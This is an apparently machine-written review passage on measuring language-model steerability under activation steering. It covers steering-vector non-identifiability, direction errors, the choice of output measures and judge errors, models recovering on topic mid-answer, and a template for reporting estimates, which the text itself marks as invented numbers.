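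Steering vectors raise an identifiability problem of their own. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that infinitely many vectors produce the same behaviour. For a small push, the logits change by approximately $\alpha J v$, where the matrix $J$, called the Jacobian, contains the response of every logit to every number in the hidden state. If a vector $v_0$ has no effect, so that $Jv_0 = 0$, then

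$$J(v + v_0) = Jv,$$

and no measurement of the output can tell $v + v_0$ from $v$. Suppose the later layers respond only to the first of two numbers. The vectors (1, 0) and (1, 5) then steer the model identically.

The argument only works if some directions have exactly no effect, and it isn't clear that a real model has any such directions. $J$ has one row for each token in the vocabulary, many more than the hidden state has dimensions, so every direction could have at least a slight effect. $J$ also changes with the prompt, and $v_0$ would have to have no effect for every prompt. It is more likely that many directions have small effects, which would make different vectors hard to tell apart in practice, though still possible in principle.

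Venkatesh and Kurapath estimated the number of ineffective directions from how much hidden states varied over 200 prompts. In Llama 3.1 8B, the states varied noticeably along only about 60 directions. But if the researchers recorded one hidden state per prompt, the 200 states could vary along at most 199 directions, so at least 95% of Llama's 4,096 dimensions would appear ineffective regardless of whether the model uses them. Pushing a hidden state along a direction can also change the output even if the states hardly vary along that direction.

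Their experiments tested the claim more directly by steering Llama and Qwen 2.5 3B toward five traits, such as formality and politeness, and having classifiers score the outputs for 100 prompts. They then added a random perpendicular vector of length 1 to the steering vector and measured the change in scores with Cohen's *d*, the difference between the two averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores. The average size of *d* was 0.12 in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen, below their limit of 0.2 for a negligible effect. Chance alone would give about 0.11 if the two sets of scores were independent, so the added vector had no clear effect on the traits.

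However, when the added vector was as long as the steering vector, it changed the next-token logits 54% to 105% as much as steering itself had. The outputs therefore differed, even though they scored similarly on the traits that the classifiers measured.

The researchers point out that replacing the steering vector with a random one of the same length changed the logits more than adding a perpendicular one did. Most of this difference is due to geometry. Replacing a vector with a perpendicular one of equal length is a change 1.41 times as large as adding the perpendicular one, so if every direction had the same effect, adding would change the logits 0.71 times as much as replacing. The measured ratios were 0.67 to 0.73 in Qwen and 0.47 to 0.68 in Llama, so only the Llama results are evidence of an effect beyond geometry.

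In another test, the researchers compared the difference of means with the direction along which the hidden states varied most. The cosines between the two vectors ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, yet the trait scores differed by a Cohen's *d* of at most 0.25. This small difference is evidence of equivalence only where both vectors clearly change the trait, since two vectors that do very little also give similar scores. Equivalence also seems to fail on prompts like those used to build the vectors, where adding a perpendicular vector gave a Cohen's *d* of about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness. Venkatesh and Kurapath attribute this to noisier classifier scores, but Cohen's *d* divides by the spread of the scores, so more noise should make it smaller.

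Even if the argument held exactly, researchers could still measure what a given vector does. They choose $v$ and $\alpha$ and observe the output, so the slope $s$ for that vector has a definite value even if other vectors have the same slope. Venkatesh and Kurapath agree that steering works and limit their conclusion to what a vector represents. Researchers can't tell from the output whether $v$ is the model's own direction for a concept, or whether the angle between two steering vectors reflects how two concepts are related.

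In the example with (1, 0) and (1, 5), susceptibility, measured as the slope per unit of $\alpha$, is the same for both vectors. Per unit of length, the second vector's slope is about a fifth of the first's, because most of its length has no effect. Rescaling vectors to length 1 makes studies easier to compare, but the slope still depends on the choice of vector, so it isn't a property of the model alone.

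How much uniqueness a researcher needs depends on the purpose. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) proposes that steering may require identifying only the right subspace for a concept, while editing a piece of knowledge requires identifying the individual components within that subspace.

### Errors in the direction

In a linear model, the propensity responds most strongly to pushes along one direction. A push of the same length in another direction has an effect proportional to the cosine of the angle between the two, so a steering vector with a cosine of 0.7 gives 0.7 of the full slope. If two language models are equally susceptible but their steering vectors have cosines of 0.7 and 0.9, the second model looks 29% more steerable.

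A researcher can estimate the part of this error that comes from chance by splitting the training pairs into two halves and building a vector from each. If the errors in the two vectors are independent and the cosine between the vectors is $c$, a vector from all the pairs has an expected cosine of about

$$\sqrt{\frac{2c}{1+c}}$$

with the vector that unlimited data would give. At $c = 0.5$ this is 0.82. Dividing the measured slope by 0.82 corrects for chance error, provided that this error doesn't itself affect the output.

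Splitting the data in half can't reveal an error that both halves share, such as politeness mixed into a formality vector. To find such an error, the researcher has to measure how the vector affects politeness, or build a second formality vector from differently constructed texts and compare the two vectors' effects.

### The choice of output measure

Many steerability slopes come from multiple-choice questions, where the researcher reads the logits of two answer letters at a single token. In free text, every steered token becomes part of the context for the next, and someone has to decide how strongly the finished text shows the trait. Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025), in *Beyond Multiple Choice*, tested steering on free text by having thirteen models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters summarise chats, news articles and scientific papers. They steered for topic, sentiment, readability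 and toxicity at strengths from −5 to 5, and measured most properties in more than one way. These are averages for Llama 3.2 1B on news articles:

| Measure | No steering | Strength 1 | Strength 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, from a word list | −0.02 | 0.27 | 0.86 |
| Sentiment, from a neural classifier | −0.13 | 0.12 | 0.72 |
| Toxicity, first classifier | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.27 |
| Toxicity, second classifier | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
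| Readability score (higher is simpler) | −0.59 | −0.36 | −0.30 |
| School grade needed (lower is simpler) | 12.6 | 10.2 | 11.1 |

For sentiment, the two measures give different starting levels but similar changes, 0.88 and 0.85 at a strength of 2. For toxicity, the effect is about seven times as large on one classifier as on the other. The classifier with the larger effect also has a separate label for severe toxicity, which stayed at 0.00. The readability measures differ even in the direction of the change from strength 1 to strength 2, but this may be noise because their scores vary so much between summaries.

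The toxicity results also show how a very low starting probability can hide susceptibility. Steering alone produced toxic summaries only at high strengths, where the text broke down, and Braun and colleagues conclude that safety training makes the models resistant to the vector. But when the prompt also asked for toxic language, moderate steering had a strong effect in Llama 3.2 3B. A large bias against toxicity could explain both results without any special resistance to the vector. If the log-odds of toxic text start at −9, steering that adds 3 to the log-odds raises the probability from about 0.01% to 0.25%, a change that a sample of 250 summaries would hardly reveal. If the prompt first raises the log-odds to −2, the same steering raises the probability from 12% to 73%. Unlike the classifier scores, logits could distinguish a low starting point from a small effect per unit of steering.

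A scale with a ceiling has the opposite problem. When GPT-5 mini rated the simplicity of 250 summaries from 0 to 1, the average rose from 0.17 at a strength of −1 to 0.80 without steering, but only to 0.92 at a strength of 1. The increase from −1 to 0 therefore had about five times the effect of the increase from 0 to 1 on this scale, but only about twice the effect according to the readability classifier.

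Logits measure only a preference between answers that the researcher has written. In the same check by GPT-5 mini, fluency fell from 0.98 without steering to 0.45 at a steering strength of 2, and faithfulness to the source fell from 0.93 to 0.69. Comparing the logits of two answer letters would miss these drops, so a study that makes claims about ordinary use also has to score free text.

Judges make mistakes too. Suppose a judge recognises 90% of the texts that show a trait and wrongly finds it in 10% of the others. A true rate of 5% then appears as 14%, which changes the bias from −2.9 to −1.8 in log-odds, and every change in the true rate shrinks to 80% of its size. If $h$ is the hit rate and $f$ the rate of false alarms, the researcher can correct the observed rate with

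$$\text{true rate} = \frac{\text{observed rate} - f}{h - f}.$$

Damaged text may confuse the judge more than fluent text does, so people have to check a sample at each steering strength to obtain $h$ and $f$.

In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) tried using a language model to judge whether steered answers gradually returned to the topic. On the samples the judge scored highest, its scores averaged 8.2, while scores from people who didn't know its ratings averaged 3.3. Some of this gap comes from selection, because choosing the judge's highest scores also chooses its largest overestimates. The researchers didn't use this judge for their results.

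### Recovery during an answer

A single slope is also accurate only if the effect of steering stays the same throughout an answer. McKenzie and colleagues found that models sometimes overcome steering partway through. They gave five models 38 requests for explanations and used features from sparse autoencoders to steer the models toward unrelated concepts. In one case, Llama 3.3 70B was asked to explain how to calculate a probability, but steering made it write about body positions. It then wrote that it had made a mistake, started again and gave a mostly relevant explanation, even though the steering continued.

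A judge split each answer at such explicit restarts and scored the attempts from 0 to 100. Llama 3.3 70B restarted in 7.4% of its answers and improved in 3.8%. The four smaller models improved in fewer than 1%. None of the 7,892 answers without steering contained a restart. Difference-of-means vectors gave a similar rate of 3.6% in the large model, so recovery isn't limited to features from sparse autoencoders.

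Recovery was most common at intermediate strengths, because weak steering didn't take the answer off topic and strong steering left the model unable to write a coherent correction. The model restarted in 7.4% of answers when the researchers adjusted the strength for each feature, but in at most 2.7% when they used the same strength for all features, because that strength was too high for some and too low for others.

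Reading off-topic text is enough to trigger a restart, so the model doesn't need to detect the steering in its hidden states. When McKenzie and colleagues gave the unsteered model the beginning of an off-topic answer, it corrected itself in 7% to 13.5% of cases, compared with 2% to 3% under steering. Steering also makes recovery harder, since about 95% of the unsteered model's corrections succeeded, compared with about half under steering.

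The researchers argue that something more keeps the model on topic after a restart. They compared what the steered model wrote in three situations:

| Text before the steered continuation | Relevance |
|---|---|
| None | 8.7 |
| On-topic text of matching length, written without steering | 30.4 |
| The model's own restart | 54.5 |

They conclude that on-topic context explains only about half of the improvement. However, they define recovery as a restart that improved the answer. If they chose the 447 answers in this test by that definition, the last row contains only successes, while the second row includes continuations of every quality. Selection would then explain some of the difference.

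Explicit recovery at a rate of 3.8% hardly affects an average slope. Telling the model to get back on track if it noticed itself going off topic raised the rate to 14.8%, which is enough to affect the slope. The judge counted only explicit restarts, so the rate of silent recovery is unknown. Measuring the trait separately in the early and late parts of each answer would show whether the effect fades, and would also cover methods that reduce the push over time.

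### What a credible estimate reports

The table shows what a report could contain for a steering vector and for the influence of another speaker. All the numbers are invented.

| Item | Steering vector | Another speaker |
|---|---|---|
| Output and units | Log-odds of "yes" over "no" | Answer on a scale from 0 to 100 |
| Bias before the push | −1.2 | 38 |
| Place of the push | Layer 14, every token after the prompt | One message before the question |
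| Size of the push | Vector length 6, typical hidden state 40 | Speaker's number set at random to 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 |
| Range in which the response is straight | $\alpha$ from −1 to 1 | 30 to 90 |
| Susceptibility, with 95% interval | 0.80 (0.71 to 0.89) per unit of $\alpha$ | 0.25 (0.21 to 0.29) per point |
| Spread across inputs | 12% of slopes below zero | 5% of slopes below zero |
| Control | Random directions: −0.06 to 0.05 | Number with no speaker: 0.18 |
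| Side effect | KL divergence of 0.004 on neutral text | 0.6 points on unrelated questions |

The control matters because any large disturbance can change an answer. When testing a steering vector, the control should be random directions with the same side effect, as in the comparison of probing and steering directions. When testing another speaker's influence, the control is a number in the prompt that isn't attributed to anyone. In the invented example, most of the apparent social influence would remain without a speaker.

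Researchers need to calculate the interval from prompts they did not use to build the vector or to choose the layer and range of strengths. They should resample whole prompts, not individual answers, because 50 answers to each of 20 prompts are not 1,000 independent observations. If the estimate is meant to hold for a concept in general, the prompts also need to come from several independently written datasets, because an interval from one dataset covers only questions of that kind.
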